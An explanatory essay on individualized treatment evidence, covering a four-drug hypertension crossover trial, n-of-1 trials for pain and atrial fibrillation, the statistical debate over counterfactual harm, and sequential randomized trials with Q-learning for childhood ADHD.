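Doctors usually start treating high blood pressure with one of four classes of drug that work about equally well on average. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned trial to find out whether they also work equally well in each person. Every participant would take one drug from each class (lisinopril, candesartan, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide) in random order, and take two of the four a second time. Neither participants nor staff would know which drug was in use.

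Each of the six periods lasted seven to nine weeks and began with a week of placebo to let the previous drug wear off. Participants then took a half dose for two weeks before moving to the full dose. At the end of each period, they wore a monitor that measured their blood pressure throughout the day. The main outcome was average daytime systolic pressure, the upper number in a blood pressure reading.

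Repeating two drugs shows whether the difference between them recurs in the same person. The four drugs form six pairs, and the researchers assigned about a sixth of the participants to repeat each pair. About 45 people were therefore due to take both amlodipine and lisinopril twice, which would give two independent measurements of the difference for each person.

*Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports results from 1,468 treatment periods in 270 of the 280 participants. The best drug varied from person to person by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). This variation appeared in four of the six possible pairings of drugs. The researchers ruled out large personal differences in the other two pairings, amlodipine with hydrochlorothiazide and lisinopril with candesartan. The latter result is plausible because lisinopril and candesartan both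 act on the hormone angiotensin. For most patients, then, the choice that matters is whether to take one of those two drugs or one of the other two.

On average, the best drug for each person would lower systolic pressure by 4.4 mm Hg more than a fixed choice of drug. Healio's *Effectiveness of common blood pressure drugs varies widely* (2023) reports that the gain is only 3.1 mm Hg if the fixed choice is lisinopril, the most effective of the four on average at the doses used. About 1.3 of the 4.4 mm Hg could therefore be gained by giving everyone lisinopril, without tailoring. The Hospitalist reports that the full 4.4 mm Hg is about twice what doctors achieve by doubling the dose of a first drug, and more than half of what they achieve by adding a second one.

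### Why the estimated gain is not 12 mm Hg

A careless analysis of the same trial could have produced a much larger figure. Sundström and colleagues planned the trial assuming that one person's pressure on the same treatment varies by chance with a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg. If all four drugs had the same effect and each person tried each drug once, the lowest of the four readings would still be about 12 mm Hg below that person's average. An analyst who repeated the pick-the-winner error would mistake that difference for a drug effect and promise a gain of 12 mm Hg from tailoring.

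The researchers instead estimated the gain with a mixed-effects model, which uses the repeated treatments to separate lasting responses from noise, so a single lucky period should contribute little. But they calculated the 4.4 mm Hg gain "assuming the fitted model to be true", and *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment*, the protocol for a later trial, calls it a "modelled gain". They could have checked the gain directly by giving participants their apparent best drug and measuring their blood pressure again, but the protocol ended with a doctor prescribing the drug each participant preferred.

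### Pulling one person's result toward the average

A mixed-effects model can also improve the estimate for one person by combining that person's results with everyone else's. If a doctor knows nothing about how a patient responds, the group average is the best guess. After hundreds of comparisons in the same patient, the group hardly matters. Between these extremes, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two, which statisticians call a shrinkage estimate:

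estimate = group mean + [t² / (t² + s²/k)] × (personal mean − group mean)

Here t² is the variance of the true effect between people, s² is the variance of a single comparison within one person, and k is the number of times that person repeated the comparison. The fraction in brackets ranges from 0, if everyone responds in the same way, to nearly 1, if people truly differ a lot or the person repeated the comparison many times.

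Araujo and colleagues apply this to a complete version of the simulated asthma trial from the previous section, in which the second drug was better by 188.7 mL on average. The variance of a single comparison, s², was about 23,700. Each patient had three comparisons, so noise contributed a third of that, 7,895, to the variance of a patient's average. The twelve patients' averages had a variance of 9,666. Subtracting the noise leaves 1,771 for t², so true effects varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 42 mL.

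For the patient with the highest average, 348 mL, the estimate is therefore

188.7 + [1,771 / (1,771 + 7,895)] × (348 − 188.7) = 188.7 + 0.18 × 159.3 ≈ 218 mL

Pooling removes more than four-fifths of this patient's apparent advantage and raises the estimate for the patient with the lowest average from 50 to 163 mL. All twelve estimates now lie between 163 and 218 mL, so a doctor has little reason to treat these patients differently. A patient's own results would count as much as the group average only after 13 or 14 comparisons. But pooling makes each estimate more precise, roughly halving its standard error from 89 to 44.5 mL.

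Shrinkage works well when true effects follow a bell curve around the average, as the formula assumes. If the drug instead harms one patient in fifty and helps the rest about equally, the formula would pull the harmed patient's bad result toward the average, just as it would a result that was merely unlucky. Araujo and colleagues mention an alternative model with a few distinct groups of patients, but a group that rare would be hard to identify in a small trial. Shrinking toward the overall average also requires that nothing known in advance predicts how patients will respond. If age or a genetic marker does, a patient's estimate should move toward the average for similar people.

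### What a patient could gain by testing two drugs

The 4.4 mm Hg is what doctors could achieve if they knew each patient's best drug. Sundström told Healio that the study "did not investigate methods for finding the optimal treatment for each individual". The obvious method is to have each patient try the drugs, and the shrinkage formula roughly estimates how well that would work.

Suppose that two drugs are equally good on average, and that the true difference between them varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 mm Hg. Giving everyone the better drug for them would then lower pressure by about 3.2 mm Hg compared with giving everyone the same one, which is close to the trial's estimate of 3.1 for lisinopril. If the noise in one period has a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg, as the researchers assumed, the variance of a difference between two periods is 12² + 12² = 288.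 A patient who tries each drug once gets a shrinkage factor of

64 / (64 + 288) ≈ 0.18

On average, the winning drug will appear to lower blood pressure by 15 mm Hg more than the other drug, but the true difference will be 2.7 mm Hg. Because half of the patients would have received their winning drug without testing, the average benefit of testing is half the true difference, or less than 1.4 mm Hg. Trying each drug three times would take nearly a year and raise the benefit to about 2 mm Hg. If the noise were half as large, trying each drug once would gain 2.2 mm Hg, so careful measurement could help more than extra months of treatment.

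Testing all four drugs this way is less realistic. Sundström and colleagues considered n-of-1 trials "prohibitively long" because a patient needs at least a month on the full dose before anyone can judge the effect. Trying each drug twice would take more than a year. The researchers had hoped to find blood markers that predict the best drug, so that patients could skip the tests. After the trial, Sundström told The Hospitalist that patients might alternate between two drugs and measure their own blood pressure at home. In an editorial quoted in the same article, Robert Carey of the University of Virginia called the findings "more theoretical than immediately practical" and noted that doctors and patients may find a series of test treatments too cumbersome.

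### Pain patients who designed their own trials

To find out whether testing each person is worth the effort, researchers can randomize people to the whole tailoring procedure or to a comparison group, as in the insulin trial. Here the procedure includes choosing treatments to compare, running the n-of-1 trial, discussing the results and deciding what to do next.

PREEMPT was a trial of this kind in northern California, for people whose muscle or joint pain had lasted at least six weeks. With their clinician's help, patients in the n-of-1 group chose two treatments to compare from painkillers, massage, meditation, exercise or combinations of these (Barr, Marois and colleagues, 2015, *The PREEMPT study*). They also chose whether to switch every week or every two weeks, and whether to repeat the comparison two, three or four times, within a limit of 12 weeks. A phone app called Trialist randomized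 the order, told patients when to switch, and asked about pain and side effects every day. Patients knew which treatment they were on. Afterwards, patient and clinician reviewed the results together.

The researchers planned to enroll 244 people and randomized 215, with 108 in the n-of-1 group and 107 in usual care. The main outcome was how much pain interfered with daily life after 26 weeks. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) reports no statistically significant benefit on this measure. Some secondary outcomes favored the n-of-1 group, whose members shared more in decisions about their medication and used less of it.

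A later paper, *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (Kravitz, Marois and colleagues, 2021), studied 87 people from the n-of-1 group who completed their trials and answered questions before and after. Only 21 (24%) had a clear result, meaning a probability above 97.5% that one treatment reduced pain more than the other. If no one's two treatments had differed in effect, about four people would have had such a result by chance, so some of these differences were probably real. They may partly reflect patients' expectations, though, because the trials were not blinded.

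With a looser definition, 63% of the trials had a winner. One treatment only had to look better for pain, by any amount, and for at least three of five other outcomes, such as sleep and fatigue. Even if two treatments were identical, one would still look better for pain, and it would have a 50% chance of also looking better on at least three of the other five outcomes if those varied independently. The chance is probably higher, because sleep and fatigue tend to improve or worsen along with pain.

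Patients often did not follow even the clear results. Before their trials, 62 of the 87 people preferred one of their two treatments. By the strict definition, the results confirmed nine of these preferences, contradicted three and left 50 unresolved. None of the three people whose preferences were contradicted switched to the other treatment. Across the whole group, almost three quarters of those with unclear results still had a definite preference after their trials.

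Interviews with 33 patients who had reviewed their results suggest some reasons (Whitney, Ward and colleagues, 2018, *Patient Perceptions of Their Own Data in mHealth Technology–Enabled N-of-1 Trials*). Many had got more out of keeping a daily record than out of the final comparison. When asked which of six graphs had helped them least in choosing a treatment, 16 of 30 people picked one of the two that showed the size of the difference and its uncertainty. One patient said that the clinician "had no idea what the graphs meant". Another had invented a third treatment plan and followed it for the last half of the trial. The randomized comparison influenced these patients' decisions less than the researchers had intended, but the patients may have chosen sensibly, since they knew things about their lives that the app did not record.

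### Heart rhythm, theophylline and the rest of the evidence

People with atrial fibrillation have episodes of irregular heartbeat, which many of them blame on triggers such as alcohol, caffeine or lack of sleep. In the I-STOP-AFib trial, people in the n-of-1 group used a phone app to test a suspected trigger on themselves, in randomly ordered periods of exposure and avoidance. A portable device recorded their heart rhythm when they felt an episode. The researchers recruited 446 people by email and ran the trial remotely, but lost nearly 30% of them. According to Samuel and colleagues, the n-of-1 group did not have significantly better quality of life, the primary outcome, but it had fewer episodes. Fewer episodes would be a real benefit, but the finding needs confirmation in another trial because it was a secondary outcome and participants knew which group they were in.

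Two early randomized trials compared n-of-1 trials with usual care for adults with irreversible narrowing of the airways. Both tested theophylline, the asthma drug that prompted the modern n-of-1 trial. In the first, patients who went through n-of-1 trials used less theophylline than those in usual care, but the primary outcome was not significantly better. The second accepted a wider range of patients and followed them for a year instead of six months, and it also found no significant benefit on the primary outcome.

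Samuel and colleagues searched for every trial that had compared n-of-1 trials with another approach to care. They list 12, of which eight had published results, although two of those eight are separate reports on PREEMPT. Only one showed a significant benefit in its primary outcome, and it is weak evidence. Its primary outcome was how acceptable parents of children with attention deficit disorder found the drug methylphenidate, rather than the children's symptoms. The researchers compared a clinic that routinely used n-of-1 trials with two that did not, without randomizing the families, so any difference between the clinics or their patients could explain the result. They also had outcome data for fewer than half of the participants after eight weeks.

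### Why testing has not clearly improved health

One explanation is that people differ too little for testing to help. The Swedish trial makes this unlikely for blood pressure drugs, but it provides no evidence about painkillers or heart rhythm triggers. PREEMPT doesn't settle the question for pain, because different participants compared different treatments, so their results don't show whether the same treatment works better for some people than for others. Tailoring may help in hypertension but do very little in other conditions.

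The evidence is stronger for a shortage of data per person. Three quarters of the PREEMPT participants finished without a clear answer about pain, despite answering questions every day for up to 12 weeks. An unclear result is still useful, because the treatment that looks better is more likely to be better than worse. If both options are equally safe and cheap, following the result makes sense. But the average gain will be small, as in the blood pressure example, where one comparison captured less than half of the possible benefit.

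Patients' reluctance to follow their results probably explains less than it first seems to. By the strict definition, only three of the 87 patients had results that contradicted their preference, and nine more started out undecided and got a clear result. The trial gave only these 12 patients, about 14%, a strong reason to choose something they might not have chosen anyway. Even if the other 75 had always followed their results, little could have changed for them unless they were willing to act on weak evidence.

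This also shows why such trials need to be large. If each of the 12 had gained 10 points on the pain interference scale, a full standard deviation and a very large improvement, the average gain across the n-of-1 group would have been 1.4 points. With a little over 100 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups would be about 2.7 points, so PREEMPT would probably have missed it. Detecting it with 80% probability would take around 800 people per group. Most of the trials that Samuel and colleagues found had fewer than 70 participants in total, which they think probably kept the trials from finding significant benefits.

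The design of the comparison group can also hide a benefit or create a false one. Patients in an n-of-1 trial usually see their clinicians more often and pay closer attention to their symptoms, which may help them whatever the trial finds. To rule this out, researchers in a trial with 51 osteoarthritis patients gave the comparison group equally frequent visits. Pain and disability improved somewhat more in the n-of-1 group, but the difference was not significant. However, the researchers left the comparison group's extra visits out of their cost calculation, which made the n-of-1 trials look relatively expensive.

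The published trials are compatible with testing each person having no benefit, or a modest benefit that the trials were too small to detect. The more serious problem for an AI adviser that runs experiments on its users is that a few weeks of data reveal little about one person, even when that person records symptoms daily and the order of treatments is random.

Hypertension looks like the best condition for a decisive trial, because people do respond differently to the drugs and blood pressure is easy to measure. If a year of testing two drugs lowered pressure by 2 mm Hg on average, and pressure varied between patients as much as Sundström and colleagues assumed in their planning, researchers would need about 1,300 people per group to detect the benefit reliably. Adjusting for each person's starting pressure would reduce that number. Trials of procedures that predict the best drug are less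 demanding for patients, and recruitment may be easier. *Pharmacogenomics-guided personalized therapy for hypertension* (2026) describes one that enrolled 776 outpatients at eight hospitals to compare gene-guided prescribing with conventional care.

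## Outcomes that happen once: the dispute over individual harm

Testing treatments on one person requires an outcome that can recur, such as a blood pressure reading or a day of pain. A patient can die only once, so no experiment on her can compare her survival with a drug to her survival without it. Evidence about whom the drug saves and whom it kills has to come from groups. Statisticians disagree about how much of this can be learned from group data, and about whether knowing it should affect treatment at all.

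The dispute is mostly about one invented example, a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomized trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% survive without it.

### What the trial leaves open

Suppose that each patient's fate is fixed for either choice. The drug saves some patients, who survive only if they take it, and kills others, who survive only if they don't. The rest survive either way or die either way. The survivors in the treated group are the people the drug saves plus those who survive either way, and the survivors in the untreated group are the people it would have killed plus those who survive either way:

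saved + survive either way = 49%

killed + survive either way = 21%

Subtracting one line from the other gives saved − killed = 28%. The share who survive either way can be anything from 0% to 21%. If it is 21%, the drug kills nobody and saves 28%. If it is 0%, the drug kills 21% and saves 49%. The trial therefore shows that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of patients and kills between 0% and 21%.

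Two populations of 100 people at the ends of these ranges look like this:

| | Saved | Killed | Survive either way | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 28 | 0 | 21 | 51 |
| Population B | 49 | 21 | 0 | 30 |

In both populations, 49 people survive if everyone takes the drug and 21 survive if nobody does. A larger trial would measure those two numbers more precisely, but it could not distinguish the populations.

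### Adding what people choose for themselves

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl argue that patients have reason to care about individual effects that cancel out across a population. They imagine a drug that relieves pain and leaves the death rate at 10%. It may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of people and kill another 10%. They expect people with mild pain to take it in the first case and refuse it in the second.

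Their proposal is to combine the trial with a survey of people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. In their example, men and women have almost identical trial results but different survey results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survival with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial: survival without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: share who chose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survival among those who chose it | 27% | 70% |
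| Survey: survival among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |

Of every 100 men (population B), 70 choose the drug and 49 of those survive. According to the trial, 49 of the 100 would survive if all of them took the drug, and 21 would survive if none did. The men who choose the drug already account for all 49 survivors in the first case, so the 30 who avoid it would all have died on it. The drug would therefore have killed the 21 of them who survive without it. Those 21 account for all the survivors in the second case, so every man who chose the drug would have died without it, and it saved the 49 who lived.

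Of every 1,000 women, 700 choose the drug, and 189 of those survive. If all 1,000 took it, 489 would survive, so the other 300 survivors must be the 300 women who avoided it. The drug would therefore kill none of them. If nobody took it, 210 would survive, which is the number of women who avoided it and survived. This means that no woman who chose the drug would have lived without it, so it cannot have killed any of them either. The drug therefore kills no women and saves 279 in 1,000 (489 minus 210), or about 28%.

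Part of the general formula is easy to state. Let T be the survival rate if everyone takes the drug, C the rate if nobody does, and F the rate when people choose freely. Then

share killed ≥ the largest of 0, C − T, F − T and C − F

Among men, 70% survive under free choice (F) and 49% would survive if everyone took the drug (T), a difference (F − T) of 21 percentage points. Anyone who survives under free choice but would die if everyone took the drug must have avoided it, so the drug would have killed that person.

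The calculation assumes that the trial participants and the survey respondents come from the same population. It also assumes consistency, meaning that a person responds to the drug in the same way whether she chose it or a researcher assigned it. Everyone in the trial must take the assigned treatment, there must be no placebo effects, and the survey must measure survival accurately. Mueller and Pearl do not need to assume that people who choose the drug resemble those who avoid it. Confounding helps them because people's choices may reflect unrecorded facts about their health.

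These premises are demanding. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in *Personalized Decision Making* that clinical experts rarely rely on consistency, because joining a study creates fears and expectations that affect how patients respond. Trials also recruit by strict health criteria. The men's figures leave no room for such discrepancies. If 71% of the men who chose the drug had survived instead of 70%, they alone would have accounted for 49.7 survivors per 100 men, more than the 49 the trial allows for all men, so at least one premise would be false. If 60% had survived, the exact figure of 21% killed would become a range from 14% to 21%. With 1,000 men in each arm of the trial, chance alone gives both the 49% survival rate and the minimum share killed a margin of error of about 3 points.

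### Should the number killed matter?

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". A patient who knows only the trial results has a 49% chance of survival with the drug and a 21% chance without it, so they argue that she should take it, whichever population she belongs to. By the same reasoning, the patient with mild pain can take the painkiller, because her risk of dying is 10% either way.

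They object to basing a decision on a pair of outcomes that nobody can observe together. They also object to treating no drug as the neutral default, which makes a death caused by the drug count for more than a death the drug would have prevented. And they doubt the method would often give a clear answer. The share of people killed by the drug can be known exactly only if, both among those who choose the drug and among those who avoid it, either taking it or not taking it leads to certain death or certain survival. Mueller and Pearl's example meets this condition for both sexes, but real data rarely would.

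Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out what it costs to give extra weight to harm. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, write such a rule as

treat if saved > (1 + λ) × killed

where λ measures the aversion to harm. At λ = 0, the rule simply picks the option with better average survival. At λ = 2, the drug must save more than three people for each one it kills. In population A it passes easily. In population B it saves 49 and kills 21, and since 49 is less than 63, the rule withholds it. Survival then falls from 49 people to 21, so avoiding 21 deaths from the drug leads to 28 more deaths overall.

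Always choosing the option with the best expected survival gives the highest survival rate any rule can achieve. A penalty for harm therefore leads to more deaths whenever it changes that choice. Someone might accept this because they consider killing worse than failing to save. But Sarvet and Stensrud add that patients could never find out whether a policy with this penalty had served them well, because its success depends partly on outcomes that did not happen.

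### The same survey without counterfactuals

Mueller and Pearl replied in a 2023 commentary that a counterfactual approach, which considers what would have happened under the other choice, is "vital for effective decision-making policies". In their example, judging by average survival alone would mean giving the drug to every man, although it would kill 21% of them. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help mathematicians calculate real quantities.

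Sarvet and Stensrud answered in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that this comparison was uneven, because only the counterfactual analysis had used the survey. An ordinary analysis can use it too, since it records which treatment each man intended to take. Among men who would choose the drug, 70% survive with it and none survive without it. The figures are reversed among men who would avoid it. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose and treats him accordingly raises survival from 49% to 70%. Mueller and Pearl had calculated that 70% of men would survive if researchers found a marker for those the drug kills, and in their own example a man's intention is such a marker.

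This rule requires only average outcomes in two groups. Researchers could test it by asking trial participants, before randomizing them, what they would choose. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that, if the two datasets can be validly combined, a counterfactual analysis detects some harm exactly when an ordinary analysis finds a group that does worse with treatment. This largely answers the claim that only counterfactuals can reveal the danger to men. The proof does not settle how much weight a death caused by treatment deserves, and it relies on similar premises about combining the data. Intentions must also keep the same meaning for future patients. If an AI adviser makes its recommendation before a man has formed his own view, his stated intention may not be as informative as it was in the survey.

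### Is it irrational to care about the outcome that did not happen?

Other critics argue that giving weight to counterfactual harm is incoherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a person who must fire one of two guns at himself, each with one bullet. One gun has six chambers and the other has seven, so the second is safer. Suppose he values being saved by the six-chamber gun at 1 and being saved by the seven-chamber gun at only 0.5, where "saved" means that the other gun would have killed him. If the two outcomes are independent, the values are

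six chambers: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42

seven chambers: 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42

He should therefore choose the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) apply the numbers from the roulette example to a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. About 83% of people would avoid rearrest if released and 86% if given bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%. A judge who considers harm done by the state worse than a failure to prevent crime might reasonably choose release. The utility function is the same as in the roulette example, so Koch et al. conclude that whether the function makes sense depends on the setting.

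They also prove a general result about counterfactual utilities, which score a decision by the outcomes of all the options, including those not chosen. The usual axioms of rational choice require, among other things, that preferences not be circular. Counterfactual utilities satisfy these axioms if the preferences concern the full set of possible outcomes, but can violate them if the preferences concern only what actually happens. Adding the axiom that outcomes of options not chosen are irrelevant reduces counterfactual utilities to ordinary utility. In effect, Dawid and Senn accept that axiom and Mueller and Pearl reject it.

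A utility can be coherent without being measurable. Koch and colleagues report that separate data on each option are always enough to calculate an expected counterfactual utility only if the utility is additive, meaning that it scores each option's outcome separately and adds the scores. With only two options, every additive utility ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility. A non-additive harm penalty, like the one for λ = 2, generally depends on how many people the drug saves and how many it kills, which a trial alone does not reveal.

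With three treatments, comparing two at a time can still lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a hypothetical example with tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection.
- On strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant disease.
- On weak antibiotics, a sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop disease with less resistance, which is still worse than latent infection.

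At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. An adviser that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many people as it harmed could therefore return to its first recommendation. Koch and colleagues show that scoring the available options together avoids this cycle, but the ranking of two treatments may then depend on which others are available.

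### What an evaluator would need

An evaluator who accepts a penalty for harm does not need to know exactly how many people the drug kills. Because saved minus killed equals the average effect, the rule above is the same as

treat if killed < average effect / λ

With an average effect of 28% and λ = 2, the drug passes if it kills fewer than 14%. Watson and Beckers add an invented survey to the original trial and calculate what follows from different assumptions:

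| Evidence and assumptions | Saved | Killed | Decision at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 28–49% | 0–21% | undecided |
| Trial and survey | 28–44% | 0–16% | undecided |
| Also: the drug lowers nobody's chance of survival | 28–39.5% | 0–11.5% | treat |
| Also: the drug kills nobody | 28% | 0% | treat |

A drug that lowers nobody's chance of survival could still kill up to 11.5% of patients, because Watson and Beckers do not assume that each patient's fate is fixed. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of survival with or without a useless pill, and the two outcomes are independent, like separate coin tosses. There is then a 25% probability that she would live without the pill and die with it. By this definition, even a useless pill does harm, so a penalty chosen on the assumption of fixed fates would be too strict. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) developed this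 view of counterfactuals as a compromise between Pearl and Dawid, who doubts that fates are fixed.

Data can refute the assumption that the drug lowers nobody's chance of survival, but cannot confirm it. If the assumption is true, the survival rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rate when nobody is treated and the rate when everyone is. In Watson and Beckers' survey, the rate under free choice is 42%, which is within that range. Among Mueller and Pearl's men, it is 70%, well above the 49% who survive when everyone takes the drug, so the assumption is false for them.

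Suppose an AI system recommends this drug to a particular man. Dawid and Senn would want the evaluator to compare survival with and without the drug among people who share his characteristics in the system's data. Under Sarvet and Stensrud's analysis, those characteristics would also include what he intended to do before he saw the recommendation. The evaluator could later check the system's policy by counting deaths. Mueller and Pearl would also ask for a survey of the same population, limits on the shares of people the drug would save and kill, and the man's own view of how to weigh them. If the system penalizes harm, its developers would have to state the size of the penalty and any assumption they used to narrow the limits. The evaluator could then measure how many lives are lost because of the penalty by running a trial that compares survival under the system's policy with survival under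 one that always picks the treatment with the better average result.

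## Attention deficit disorder: testing rules that adapt treatment to response

Treating a chronic condition takes a series of decisions, each depending on how the last one turned out, whereas the invented drug in the previous section required only one. A doctor might start a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on a low dose of medication, check the child's behavior after two months, and then raise the dose, add behavior therapy or change nothing.

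A dynamic treatment regime is a policy with more than one decision point. Its sequence of decision rules changes treatment according to how the person has responded so far. One example is "start with behavior therapy, and after eight weeks add medication if the child is still struggling". Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with sequences of decisions, call the same thing a target policy (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Researchers can test a regime on a group, as they did the insulin program, even though two children on the same regime may get different treatments.

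*Experimental Design and Primary Data Analysis Methods for Comparing Adaptive Interventions* (Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues, 2012) describes the sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART), a design for testing rules that adapt treatment to response. Researchers randomize people to a first treatment, see how they respond, and then randomize some or all of them again. They could make both random assignments at the start, but waiting lets them use what they have learned in the meantime. For example, they can make sure that the second-stage groups contain equal numbers of families who stuck to the first treatment.

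### A second coin toss for children who need more help

Professional bodies disagree about whether to begin treating ADHD with medication, behavior therapy, or both at once. Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues (2016) report a SMART in *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD*. They randomized 152 children aged 5 to 12 and followed them through a school year, and 146 completed the study.

The first coin toss assigned each child to a low dose of either medication or behavior therapy. The medication was methylphenidate, a stimulant, given during school hours, usually at 10 mg a day. Behavior therapy consisted of eight group training sessions for the parents, social skills sessions for the child, and a daily report card. On the card, the teacher recorded whether the child had met a few personal goals, such as finishing work, and the parents rewarded good days at home.

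After eight weeks, and every month after that, the researchers checked whether each child needed more help. At school, a child normally counted as a non-responder if the teacher reported a need for more treatment and the child was consistently meeting fewer than 75% of the daily goals. Two clinicians who were not treating the child and did not know which treatment had come first had to agree. Children who were doing well stayed on their first treatment unless they got worse later. The researchers randomly assigned the others a second time, either to more of the same treatment or to adding the other one.

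This produced four regimes. The main outcome was how often a child broke classroom rules, which visiting observers counted near the end of the year. Teachers also recorded disciplinary events outside class, such as being sent to the principal.

| First treatment | If the response is insufficient | Rule violations per hour (95% confidence interval) | Disciplinary events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
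| Behavior therapy | More behavior therapy | 7.2 (5.8–9.0) | 2.6 |
| Behavior therapy | Add medication | 9.3 (7.6–11.4) | 0.9 |
| Medication | Higher dose | 12.7 (9.0–18.0) | 1.9 |
| Medication | Add behavior therapy | 14.3 (11.1–18.5) | 5.5 |

Children who started with behavior therapy broke 8.4 rules an hour on average, against 12.6 for those who started with medication (p < 0.01). This is the trial's firmest result and the only comparison for which the researchers had planned the sample size. But parents and teachers knew which treatment a child was getting, and the observers probably did too, because they also noted whether teachers were using the behavioral techniques.

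The ranking of the four regimes is less certain. Pelham and colleagues conclude that the best one starts with behavior therapy and adds medication if needed. It had the fewest disciplinary events and the lowest parent ratings of defiant behavior. But adding more behavior therapy instead of medication did better on the main outcome, by a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The eight outcomes and six possible pairs of regimes gave 48 comparisons. Even if all four regimes were equally good, we would expect about five of these to meet the looser threshold of p < 0.10 that the researchers used to identify trends.

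### Why early response is a poor guide to the first step

Children who started with behavior therapy ended the year with a third fewer rule violations than those who started on medication. If the researchers had judged the first treatments by early results, they would have favored medication, because only 47% of the children who started on it needed more treatment at school, compared with 67% of those who started with behavior therapy.

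A likely reason is that starting with medication made it harder to add behavior therapy later. Parents who began with behavior therapy attended six of the eight training sessions on average. Among parents who were offered the training only after medication had proved insufficient, 60% attended none. The two groups are not quite comparable, since the second includes only families whose children needed more help. Still, the gap is large, and parents who have already tried an easy treatment may well be reluctant to start one that takes much more work.

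Separate trials of each step could have led to a worse regime. Suppose researchers had first chosen medication because fewer children needed anything more, and then run a second trial on the children it didn't help enough. They would probably have found that a higher dose did slightly better than adding behavior therapy. Their regime would then have been medication followed by a higher dose, which had 12.7 violations an hour, compared with 7.2 for another regime. Nahum-Shani and colleagues give such delayed effects as a reason to study the whole sequence in one trial.

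### Counting the children who followed a regime

To estimate the value of a regime, researchers use the outcomes of children whose treatment matched it. A simple average of those outcomes would be wrong because the design leaves too few non-responders in the group. A child who responds to behavior therapy needs one favorable coin toss to match the regime "behavior therapy, then add medication if needed", while a non-responder needs two.

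Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by giving each child a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the treatments that child was assigned. Responders had a 1/2 chance of matching the regime, so each gets a weight of 2. Non-responders had a 1/4 chance, so each gets a weight of 4. Pelham and colleagues used these weights. The table applies them to an invented trial of 180 children, half of whom start with behavior therapy:

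| Group | Children | Weight | Children represented | Violations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to behavior therapy | 30 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| Did not respond, medication added | 30 | 4 | 120 | 9 |
| Did not respond, more behavior therapy | 30 | 0 | 0 | not used |
| Started with medication | 90 | 0 | 0 | not used |

The value of the regime is the weighted average:

(60 × 6 + 120 × 9) / 180 = 8.0 violations per hour

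The unweighted average for the 60 children who match the regime is 7.5. This overstates how well the regime works, because responders make up half of those children but only a third of all children who start with behavior therapy.

The 30 responders also match the regime "behavior therapy, then more behavior therapy if needed", so they count toward both estimates. This reduces the number of participants needed, but the analysis has to account for the overlap when it compares the two regimes. Because the researchers assigned treatments at random, they know the exact probability of each assignment, which analysts using hospital records have to estimate.

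### Working backward from the last decision

A SMART can also help researchers build regimes that use more information than the ones in its design. For example, they might choose the second treatment according to how well the family stuck to the first. Building these regimes is difficult because the best first treatment depends on what will follow it.

Backward induction solves this by starting with the last decision. In another invented trial, the outcome is a school performance score from 0 to 100:

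| | Behavior therapy first | Medication first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of children who respond | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Score of responders | 80 | 78 |
| Score of non-responders given more of the same | 50 | 62 |
| Score of non-responders given the other treatment too | 74 | 60 |
| Average if non-responders get the better second step | 76 | 70 |
| Average if a coin toss decides the second step | 68 | 69.5 |

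For non-responders, the better second step after behavior therapy is to add medication, and after medication it is to raise the dose. If every non-responder gets the better second step, starting with behavior therapy gives an average of 1/3 × 80 + 2/3 × 74 = 76, while starting with medication gives 70. Comparing only the first treatments would favor medication, by 69.5 to 68, because half of the non-responders in the trial got the worse second step.

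Q-learning applies this idea to trial data. The Q stands for the quality of an option. If x is what the researchers know about a child at the start, a₁ and a₂ are the two treatments, and h is everything known by the time of the second decision, then

Q₂(h, a₂) = average outcome of children with history h who get a₂

Q₁(x, a₁) = average, over children with characteristics x who get a₁, of the highest Q₂(h, a₂) available to each

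The learned rule picks the a₁ with the highest Q₁, then the a₂ with the highest Q₂. Few children share the same history, so analysts estimate each Q with a regression, a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the history and the treatment.

Putting both treatments and all the information into one regression can bias the choice of first treatment. Suppose medication is easier to stick to than behavior therapy. The families who stick to behavior therapy will then be unusually well organized, and their children might have done well anyway. A regression that compares families with equal adherence will therefore make behavior therapy look better than it is. In *Q-Learning*, Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues simulated a similar problem in 1,000 datasets of 500 people each. The first treatment had no effect on the outcome. The single regression estimated its effect at −0.10 on average,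 while the Q-learning estimates centered on zero.
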